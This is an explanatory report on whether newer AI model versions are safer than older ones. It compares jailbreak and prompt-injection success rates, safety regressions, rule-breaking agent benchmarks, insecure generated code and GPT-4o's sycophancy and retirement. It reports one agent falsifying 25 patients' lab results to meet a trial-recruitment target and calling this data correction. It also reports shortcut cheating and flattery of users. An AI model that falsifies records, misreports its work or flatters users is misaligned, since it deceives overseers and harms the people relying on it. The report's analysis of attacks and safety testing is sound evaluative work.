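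The success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, such as someone who can send an assistant hundreds of e-mails. In the coding test, the attacking software had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Without added safeguards, it succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 13 against Opus 5, a much smaller improvement than the drop in the rate per attempt.

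In some tests, attacks succeeded more often against earlier Claude versions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives a success rate of 50.7% for attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 while browsing, before added safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, an attacker had got through in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In coding tests, the success rate against the same model was zero. A later system card gives a coding rate of 7.03% for Opus 4.8, which may reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model. Rates can be compared fairly only if they come from the same test, run at about the same time.

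OpenAI's models improved much less over a similar period. Anthropic's system card includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks that try to make a model leak private data, destroy files or move money. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of succeeding against Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against Opus 5. The chance was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers who had to stay on GPT-5.5 were almost as well protected against these attacks as those who upgraded.

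The cheaper GPT-5.6 models did worse than GPT-5.5, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Customers in the United Arab Emirates had both Luna and GPT-5.5 among their local options in November 2026. For those who worry mainly about prompt injection, the older model looks like the better choice.

Anthropic published these comparisons and has an interest in how its rivals look. It also tested Claude without added safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some. Neither point does much to explain why two OpenAI models performed about equally well in the same test.

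An upgrade can also improve resistance to one kind of attack but not another. Opus 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at ignoring instructions hidden in code, but when users openly asked for help with malware and similar projects, it refused 89.0% of the requests and Opus 4.8 refused 89.4%. A few weeks later, after Anthropic had updated that test, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a refusal rate of only 83.6% for Opus 5. Differences of a few points between system cards are therefore weak evidence that one version is safer than another.

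### Why old attacks favour new models

A new model may do well on jailbreak tests only because the attacks suit older models. For jailbreak methods that required a model for developing attacks, Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini, so the attacks may work better on older models than on recent ones. Companies can also train their next model to refuse published jailbreaks, which protects it against those attacks but perhaps not against new ones.

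Anthropic's coding test has the same problem. The attacking software practised on earlier models before facing the latest ones, so it may have been better prepared for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 5. Anthropic mentions no such practice in its computer-use test, where the gain was just as large, so the practice probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

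Xu and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection from early 2024, so the requests could have been in newer models' training data. They ran two further experiments and concluded that this exposure could not fully account for the newer models' better results.

Attack contests can also distort a comparison. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, so a benchmark made from those attacks is harder on those models than on models released later. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic left out models that recent contests had targeted, including some older ones. The comparison of Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 seems to avoid this problem, because the benchmark dates from the first quarter of 2026 and both models came out later.

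As attacks improve, people on old versions are at greater risk. Davies says that whenever companies strengthen their defences, his team finds more sophisticated ways through, and he expects attacks to keep getting more complex. An old model's weights don't change, so its test score at release comes to overstate its safety unless the company updates the safeguards around it.

Xu and colleagues wrote jailbreaks for four models and tried them on three others. For three of the 13 methods, the jailbreaks worked better on the other three models than on the ones they were written for. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the first model has stronger safeguards than the second. A jailbreak written for the latest model may therefore work on its predecessor even if it fails on the latest model.

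### Attackers can choose another model

People who want to misuse a model can look for a weak one anywhere, so a late release in their own country changes little for them. The weakest useful model may also be a recent one. Davies's comparison of current models suggests that an attacker who gives up on the best-defended company's model can jailbreak a competitor's in half an hour. He says in his talk that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

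In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that is still roughly right, a determined attacker can do little with a closed model more than eight months old that they couldn't do with a recent open one. Retiring the old model, or releasing its replacement sooner in another country, would then do little to limit that attacker.

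This argument depends on attackers comparing models and picking the best one for their purpose. Many people who misuse AI are probably less careful. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate will tend to use whatever app is already on the phone, so the version available locally matters for that kind of misuse. However, companies have done least to strengthen safeguards against these everyday harms, so a newer version may not stop the teenager either.

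### Easier to break but less useful

An old model that gives in to every jailbreak is dangerous only if its answers are good enough to help. The risk from one attempt at misuse is roughly:

*risk per attempt = chance that the jailbreak works × chance that the model's help is enough to cause the harm*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to get help with a serious cyberattack. Jailbreaks work 60% of the time on the old model, but its help is enough to carry out the attack in only 1% of those cases. On the new model, jailbreaks work 10% of the time, and its help is enough in 8% of those cases.

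| | Jailbreak works | Help is enough | Attacks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 1% | 6 |
| New model | 10% | 8% | 8 |
| New model with a better classifier | 5% | 8% | 4 |

The old model is six times easier to jailbreak, but the new one causes more harm because its help is eight times as likely to be enough for an attack. Attackers who understand this will choose the new model and carry out eight attacks.

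If the company then halves the new model's jailbreak rate with a better classifier, attackers will switch to the old model and carry out six attacks. To reduce that to four, the company also has to retire the old model or protect it properly. An old version left in service can therefore cancel part of the benefit of better safeguards on a new one.

A delay in one country has a much smaller effect. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 attackers live in a country where only the old model is on sale, and none of them can get around the restriction. Before the company improves the classifier, they cause 0.12 attacks, compared with 0.16 if they could buy the new model. After the improvement, they would choose the old model anyway, so the delay makes no difference.

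The real numbers are unknown, but the institute's tests give some idea of how quickly usefulness has grown. At the start of 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. The first models that could write workable laboratory protocols appeared in late 2024. The institute also studied people without scientific training who used leading models to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet.

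A model from early 2024 is therefore probably a poor source of help for a would-be weapon-maker, however easily its safeguards can be bypassed. That reassurance will not apply to later models as they age. A 2025 model still in service in 2027 will have the abilities of 2025, and attackers will have had two more years to find ways around its safeguards.

Companies also can't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less accurate. Jailbreaks did this to Claude Opus 4, but the institute's attacks had little effect on accuracy.

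The institute doesn't expect companies to keep every capable model well defended forever, because developing a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time. It thinks strong safeguards on the best models can still provide an "adaptation buffer", a period for defenders to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. A release delay could shorten that period for defenders who need the newest model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

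Anthropic sometimes uses an older model because it is less capable. When a classifier flags certain risky requests to Opus 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that this arrangement did slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of good behaviour, but judged it safer overall because Opus 4.8 can do less. Fable 5.1 also passes some blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so customers who pay for the newest version sometimes get an answer from an older one.

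## Newer versions that tested worse than their predecessors

Engineers call it a regression when a newer version does worse than its predecessor on some measure. A model can regress on individual tasks even as its average improves. Suppose a new version gets 80 test questions right that the old one got wrong, and gets 30 wrong that the old one got right. Its score rises by 50, but anyone whose work depends on one of those 30 is worse off. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing model updates, cites research that found such regressions. It also points out that companies publish release notes but rarely disclose what got worse.

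Some newer versions have also done worse overall.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, tested Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Fable 5 (June) and Fable 5.1 (September). Automated attacks tried to get each model to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, such as cybersecurity, fraud and other crime, and child safety.

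All three models faced two types of attack. In the search attack, an attacking model keeps revising a request based on the target's responses. In the persuasion attack, it rewords the request only once. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, built from the same requests. Franco also ran two other attack types against the older models but not against Fable 5.1, so the comparison leaves them out.

| Successful attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
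|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 tested worse than Fable 5, with 82 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts instead of 27, so a business that upgraded had about three times the exposure of one that stayed on Fable 5. The previous upgrade, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, had cut exposure by about half, from 58 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts to 27. By the earlier formula for extra harm, a delay in the upgrade to Fable 5 would have caused harm, while a delay of the same length in the upgrade to Fable 5.1 would have prevented some.

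These rates matter most to businesses that offer a chatbot to the public, because their customers can attack only the version the business runs.

An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company and none from Anthropic, rated the response as harmful. Franco used this rule because a single judge often counts an attempt as successful when the answer begins helpfully but contains nothing harmful. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), required a majority of three judges, but one of them counted at least 99% of the cases it saw as successful, so an attempt usually needed only one more vote.

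Fable 5 had the lowest rate no matter how many of the five judges' votes Franco required. When one vote was enough, the rates were 10.39% for Opus 4.8, 4.45% for Fable 5 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. When all five judges had to agree, they were 1.37%, 0.82% and 4.11%. Opus 4.8 did better than Fable 5.1 only when at least three judges had to agree, so the test gives little reason to think that a business still on Opus 4.8, two versions behind, was safer than one on Fable 5.1.

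### Different weak points

The overall rates hide large differences between kinds of request. Franco's counts for the two attack types together give these success rates for four of the ten categories:

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |
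| Information and politics | 3.46% | 3.84% | 7.21% |

Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests. Attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time on phishing and ransomware and 21.9% on exploits (code that takes advantage of a security hole), while the rates for both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, where attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time, more often than against either other model.

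Companies worried that customers would use their coding assistants to write malware had a good reason to move from Opus 4.8 to either Fable model. Those whose chatbots discuss money or relationships had some reason to stay on Fable 5, although the success rate of search attacks on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5% with the second upgrade.

### How much of the change came from the model

Fable 5 did well partly because it returned an empty response to 44% of attempts, and an empty response can't count as harmful. Fable 5.1 returned one to 24% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 9%.

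Safety classifiers probably account for many of the empty responses, since a model that declines a request usually writes a refusal. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models, got refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic later made the safeguards less intrusive. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards.

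When Franco counted only the attempts that drew an answer, most of Fable 5's advantage against the search attack disappeared. The attack succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. For persuasion, the rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, respectively, so the difference in empty responses explains little of the gap in persuasion rates. The adjustment is rough because the classifiers may have blocked the attempts most likely to succeed.

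The main caveat is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using a stronger attacking model that had become available by then. That could make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is.

Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised all the rates about equally, but persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and the search rate on child safety fell. This argument is only partly convincing, because a persuasion attack depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes one message, so a better attacker might make the most difference there. Franco also says that the search gap between the two Fable models disappears among answered attempts, but the study's figures are 9.7% and 12.1%.

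Another change in method may have made Fable 5.1 look safer. The judges saw only attempts that a scoring model had flagged, and Franco used a different scorer for the search attack on Fable 5.1. The judges confirmed 94% of the attempts flagged by the new scorer, compared with 60% for Fable 5, which suggests that the new scorer was stricter and may have missed some successes. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would resolve much of the uncertainty, but Franco has not done so and presents only the direction of the change as a finding, not its size.

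A newer model also did worse than its predecessor in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports how often each model responded harmlessly to harmful requests in seven languages. Through the API, without a system prompt or classifiers, the rate fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. The share of harmful responses therefore rose from 3.1% to 5.3%, and looser classifiers can't explain the increase. Anthropic's reviewers also found the new model "somewhat more susceptible" to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate, which fits Franco's result on persuasion.

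But with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, the two models scored almost the same, 99.54% and 99.53%, so upgrading made almost no difference on this test for people who used the app. Developers who called the newer model through the API without a similar prompt got a weaker model, though the difference was probably less than threefold.

People who stayed on Fable 5 may also have been better protected than Franco's figures suggest, because Anthropic added a stricter classifier when it brought the model back after its suspension. The results do not cover the current version, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

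### Four generations of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four models from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, one from each of four generations released between 2024 and 2026. Software started with 400 harmful requests, then altered and recombined attacks over 200 rounds, keeping the most successful of each kind. Mitra ran this process three times against each model and used a small model to judge which responses were harmful.

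The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. People who stayed on Gemma 2 when Gemma 3 came out therefore faced a little over half the attack success rate of those who upgraded. People who stayed on Gemma 3 when Gemma 4 came out faced 2.7 times the rate of those who upgraded.

All three runs against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run against Gemma 2. However, the runs against Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, and with only three runs per model, a complete split in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten. Mitra therefore doesn't claim statistical significance. A simpler test, using the 400 requests without evolved attacks, also had a higher success rate against Gemma 3 (11.3%) than against Gemma 2 (5.2%). The models also grew from 7 billion weights to 31 billion, so the comparison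 mixes the effects of generation and size.

Gemma 3 did worse mainly in two areas. Success rates rose from 17% to 80% for misinformation and from 47% to 83% for cybercrime. In Gemma 4, the cybercrime rate dropped to 2%, but the misinformation rate fell only to 53%.

Attacks rarely carried over from one generation to another. When Mitra tried each model's attacks on the other three, they succeeded 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. People who kept Gemma 2 were therefore in little danger from attacks developed for Gemma 3. But an attacker who knew which version they used could target it directly, since the software needed about four hours to develop a new set of attacks for a given model. The protection may also depend on the type of attack, because Xu and colleagues found that some jailbreaks worked better on other models than on the ones they were written for.

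### Agents that break rules to meet a target

A newer version can also be less safe when nobody is attacking it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents break rules to reach a performance target. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios. In one, an agent has to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or falsify records. MiniMax-M2.7 changed the other 25 patients' laboratory results and described this as correcting data errors.

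Each scenario comes in two forms, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes clear how much depends on it. Four judge models read what the agent did, though none judged its own runs. The benchmark now covers nine pairs of older and newer models:

| Older → newer version | Rule-breaking, older | Rule-breaking, newer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
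| Qwen, small (3 → 3.6) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 (0905 → 2.6) | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large (3 → 3.6) | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Five newer models broke the rules less often than their predecessors and four more often, which is about the split expected by chance. Only two of the differences, the increases for Grok and GPT, are clearly too large to be chance. For GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, the fall in the number of violations could be chance, but the average severity of their behaviour clearly fell.

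The GPT result is the most useful for deciding whether to upgrade. In the tests, agents broke the rules in about one run in 16 with GPT-5.1 and one in five with GPT-5.5. Real workplaces would have different rates, because Li and colleagues designed every scenario to put the target in conflict with the rules. Classifiers that look for harmful requests would probably not help much, since the requests in these scenarios are for ordinary work.

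Another test of cheating had different results for some of the same models, so a model line can evidently improve on one kind of cheating and get worse on another. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured how often models reached correct answers to science questions through improper shortcuts. The rate fell with each new version of GPT from 5.1 to 5.4 and with each new Gemini Pro. It fell for Claude Opus up to version 4.7 but rose with 4.8, which was also less accurate.

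### Security holes in generated code

People who use AI to write software have good reason to prefer newer models, with some exceptions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) compared 32 models from seven companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, 380,800 programs in all, from instructions that did not mention security. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on hostile input.

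In every family, the newest model wrote more working, secure code than the oldest. The figures imply that about 30% of GPT-4o's programs worked but had a security hole, compared with about 10% for GPT-5 and 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share for Google's models hardly changed, at about 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the newer Gemini wrote far more working programs, so the share of its working programs that had a hole was about 30%, down from somewhat under half for the older model.

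The researchers also found that some individual types of weakness had returned. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never let numbers overflow the space reserved for them, a mistake that can corrupt a program's memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro made that mistake more often than any other company's newest model. GPT-4o never produced a certain memory error in programs that worked, but OpenAI's newest models did.

OpenAI's cheaper models got worse on the widest range of weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined closely, and much less secure code on at least four. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 mini, so developers who still use it will have to switch models. If they choose Luna and don't check its code, they may introduce security holes that the older model would have avoided.

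### Why a newer version may do worse

The outside researchers could query the models but not see how companies had trained them, so they can show that a regression happened more easily than they can explain it.

One likely cause is that companies make models refuse less readily. Customers dislike having harmless requests refused, but refusing often protects a model against some attacks. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 hostile prompts to four pairs of older and newer models and had people rate the answers. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and both newer models refused less. Franco's search results also fit this explanation, but the persuasion results need a different one, because the gap between versions remained when only answered attempts were counted.

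Gemma 3 was the first Gemma that could read images, and Mitra suggests that adding this ability may have disrupted what the model had learned about refusing harmful text. So far only the timing supports this, and a change in the training data or methods would explain Mitra's data just as well. Gemma 4 also reads images and was the safest of the four, so the ability itself doesn't make a model unsafe.

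Greater skill can also create new flaws. In the code study, Santos de Moura and colleagues found an example by reading the programs that models wrote to let users search a text for a phrase. Earlier models wrote a plain search, while the newest OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek flagships wrote a more flexible one that accepts complex patterns. A hostile user can submit a pattern that overloads the computer. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability barely predicts resistance to attack, so this example doesn't show that more capable models are less safe in general.

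Training that fixes one problem may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Fable 5.1 resisted search attacks on child safety better than Fable 5 did, but was much worse at resisting persuasion attacks. That pattern is consistent with a targeted fix, but Franco doesn't know what Anthropic changed. Li and colleagues say their benchmark can't show what effect training had. To find the cause of a regression, a company would have to train two versions of a model that differ in only one respect and run the same tests on both.

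### Choosing a version by its number

Over a couple of years, a newer release date is a reasonable sign of a safer model. Nakao and Takemoto found that pattern across 72 models, and the code study found it in all seven families. Release date is a much weaker guide to which of two neighbouring releases from the same company is safer. Version numbers don't help, because companies follow no common rule in choosing them. The update from Fable 5 to 5.1 changed the result on persuasion more than the move from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 did, even though its number suggests a minor update.

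Users also have to consider which risk matters to them. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection better than any of its earlier models on an outside benchmark. This gave a firm whose assistant reads strangers' e-mails a reason to upgrade in September, but a firm running a public chatbot without its own system prompt had a reason to wait or to write a system prompt.

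A business can avoid some regressions by keeping its pinned version while it tests the new one on its own tasks. Testing need not cost much. Santos de Moura and colleagues kept within a budget of $600 for access to eight commercial models, although Franco had to abandon one type of attack on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks after every change of model and to use the model's instructions to steer it towards secure software components.

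A regulator that required everyone to use the newest version would have moved people from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. One that let a company reuse the previous version's test results for a small update would have missed the weakness in Fable 5.1. A more useful rule would require companies to run the same tests on the old and new versions, with the same attacker and judges, and publish the results for each type of harm. Anthropic's system card already does part of this, so customers could learn that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 was weaker than Fable 5. Customers can act on such a warning only if the older version is still available.

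## GPT-4o and the retirement of old models

Keeping an old version available protects customers from a bad upgrade, but it also keeps its flaws in use. GPT-4o is a well-documented example. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to the model because it flattered people, and in August it admitted that the model had sometimes missed signs of delusion. Subscribers could choose GPT-4o until February 2026, and developers can call two of its snapshots until 14 January 2027.

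### The flaw in the spring of 2025

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly by scoring its answers to prompts with several reward signals and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the update of 25 April 2025, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

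OpenAI missed the problem because none of its checks measured sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and the users who tried it before release liked it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery by restoring the earlier version and changing its system prompt, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that a good deal remained. On a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, scored 0.052. The test probably favours the newer model, because OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. Early trials with real users are better evidence, and in those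 the newer model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying ones.

OpenAI also notes that a system prompt is easy to change but has less effect than further training. Most of the improvement was therefore in GPT-5's weights, and people who stayed on GPT-4o did not get it.

GPT-4o had another weakness besides flattery. Three days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged rare instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

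Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that the company had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more suits with allegations about GPT-4o followed in November. The Raine case concerns months when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, so it is relevant to how serious the flaw was but has little bearing on the danger of staying on an old version.

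### Removal, return and retirement

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Each ChatGPT account lost GPT-4o and seven other models without advance notice when it received GPT-5, as the programmer Willison described in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). Many users had been using GPT-4o only because it was the default.

Other users wanted GPT-4o back. One, quoted by Willison, relied on it for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and roleplay, and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the loss was mainly professional for some people because their work routines had broken. Willison also cites Casey Fiesler, a professor, who says that ChatGPT should be more careful about personal decisions, but that someone who already relies on it for such advice could be hurt by losing it overnight.

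The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could choose it again. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

A model can be warm without flattering its users. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test separately (Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025)). OpenAI later used the complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly tone and adjust the model's warmth. If those controls had been ready in August, fewer people might have asked for GPT-4o.

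On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI had promised plenty of notice, but subscribers got 15 days. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and universities could keep using the model until 3 April in Custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT. Users kept their old conversations, but any new replies in them came from newer models.

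OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could mean about 700,000 people, or fewer if the company was counting daily users. The share was higher among paying customers, because OpenAI had restored the model only for them.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversations about distress

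OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) compares GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 3 October. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from hard conversations and judged whether each was what a model should say. The first column of figures below gives their results. The other two give the share of answers that met OpenAI's guidelines in automated tests.

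| Subject of the conversation | Undesired answers, October GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o | Met guidelines, August GPT-5 | Met guidelines, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, so the reported percentages are imprecise. Still, disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain improvements this large on all three subjects. A bigger concern is that OpenAI chose its raters from a group of clinicians who had also helped it decide what good answers looked like, and it trained the October model, but not GPT-4o, to give such answers.

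A press investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reports that an MIT lab also found that the newer model handled simulated mental-health crises significantly better.

The people who lost GPT-4o in August got an earlier version of GPT-5 than the October one in the table, and it is unclear whether that version was any safer for them. OpenAI doesn't give GPT-4o's scores on the automated tests or clinicians' ratings of the August version against GPT-4o. It estimates that, in real ChatGPT traffic, the October update cut undesired answers by 65% for severe mental illness, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance compared with the August version. Each of these cuts is larger than the October version's advantage over GPT-4o in the table. The two sets of figures come from different kinds of conversation, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but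 they leave open the possibility that the August version handled distress worse than GPT-4o did. People who kept using GPT-4o for the eight weeks between the two versions may have been no worse off in this respect.

The automated tests overstate how often the August version fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the mental-health and reliance tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

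On other risks, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in some areas and worse in others. According to OpenAI's August system card, the fast version of GPT-5 made 26% fewer factual errors per claim and handled requests for help with crime better. It did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers rated the sexual material as low severity. Known jailbreaks worked about equally well on both models. For requests about violence, GPT-5 stayed safe 94.8% of the time and GPT-4o 95.5%. The gain in accuracy was a good reason for users seeking reliable information to switch, but a company worried about jailbreaks had almost no reason to do so.

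OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 700,000 people were still using GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it, and they were typical users, about 1,000 would have had such a conversation each week. They probably weren't typical, since some had stayed for the model's warmth, and the real number may have been higher. Nobody can calculate the number of harmful answers from this, because OpenAI gives the percentage improvement over GPT-4o in hard cases but not how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use.

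### Do old versions get new safeguards?

People who kept GPT-4o got one new safeguard. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sends ChatGPT messages about sensitive or emotional subjects to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. GPT-4o can then answer later messages in the same conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the app would name the active model if asked.

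This arrangement narrows the safety gap between old and new models without changing the old model's weights. Its effect depends on whether the system recognises a sensitive message, and neither Turley nor OpenAI's October post gives a figure for how often it misses one. A person whose delusion builds up over weeks of cheerful conversation may never write a message that triggers the switch. The switching also annoyed some of the people it was meant to protect, because they had chosen a particular version and got a different one in their most personal conversations.

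The safeguard Turley described is a feature of ChatGPT, so a developer who calls a GPT-4o snapshot through the API needs a different one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises one in its retirement rules.

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Deprecations* page defined a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates. The company has since dropped the term, and its current page doesn't mention updates to old models. Anthropic still has a legacy stage with the same definition, but it listed no models under it in early December. Apart from two deprecated models, every version Anthropic had not retired was "active", which it defines as fully supported and recommended. Since Anthropic can change the classifiers around a model, an older active version such as Opus 4.6 can presumably get new ones, though this doesn't commit Anthropic to adding them.

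OpenAI gives developers a tool to protect an old version themselves. Since June 2026, they have been able to request moderation scores with each call, according to OpenAI's changelog. A separate model rates the user's message and the answer for harmful content, and the developer's software decides how to handle a high score. OpenAI announced the tool for two of its main API services but did not list the model versions it covers. A careful developer could check in an afternoon whether a version is covered, but the owner of a shop whose website chatbot has run untouched since 2024 is unlikely to know the option exists.

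### Three months' notice instead of six

Developers can still call two GPT-4o snapshots, one from August 2024 and one from November 2024. The August snapshot will be 29 months old when it shuts down.

That snapshot never contained the flattering update, because OpenAI had frozen its weights eight months before the update. The tests above used later versions of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so they don't measure how the August 2024 snapshot handles flattery or distress. For many businesses, other weaknesses matter more, such as the security holes in the programs GPT-4o wrote in the code study described earlier.

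OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but these customers got three months. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a small technology site, pointed out the discrepancy within a week and found no explanation for it in OpenAI's notice. OpenAI's page still gave no explanation in mid-November.

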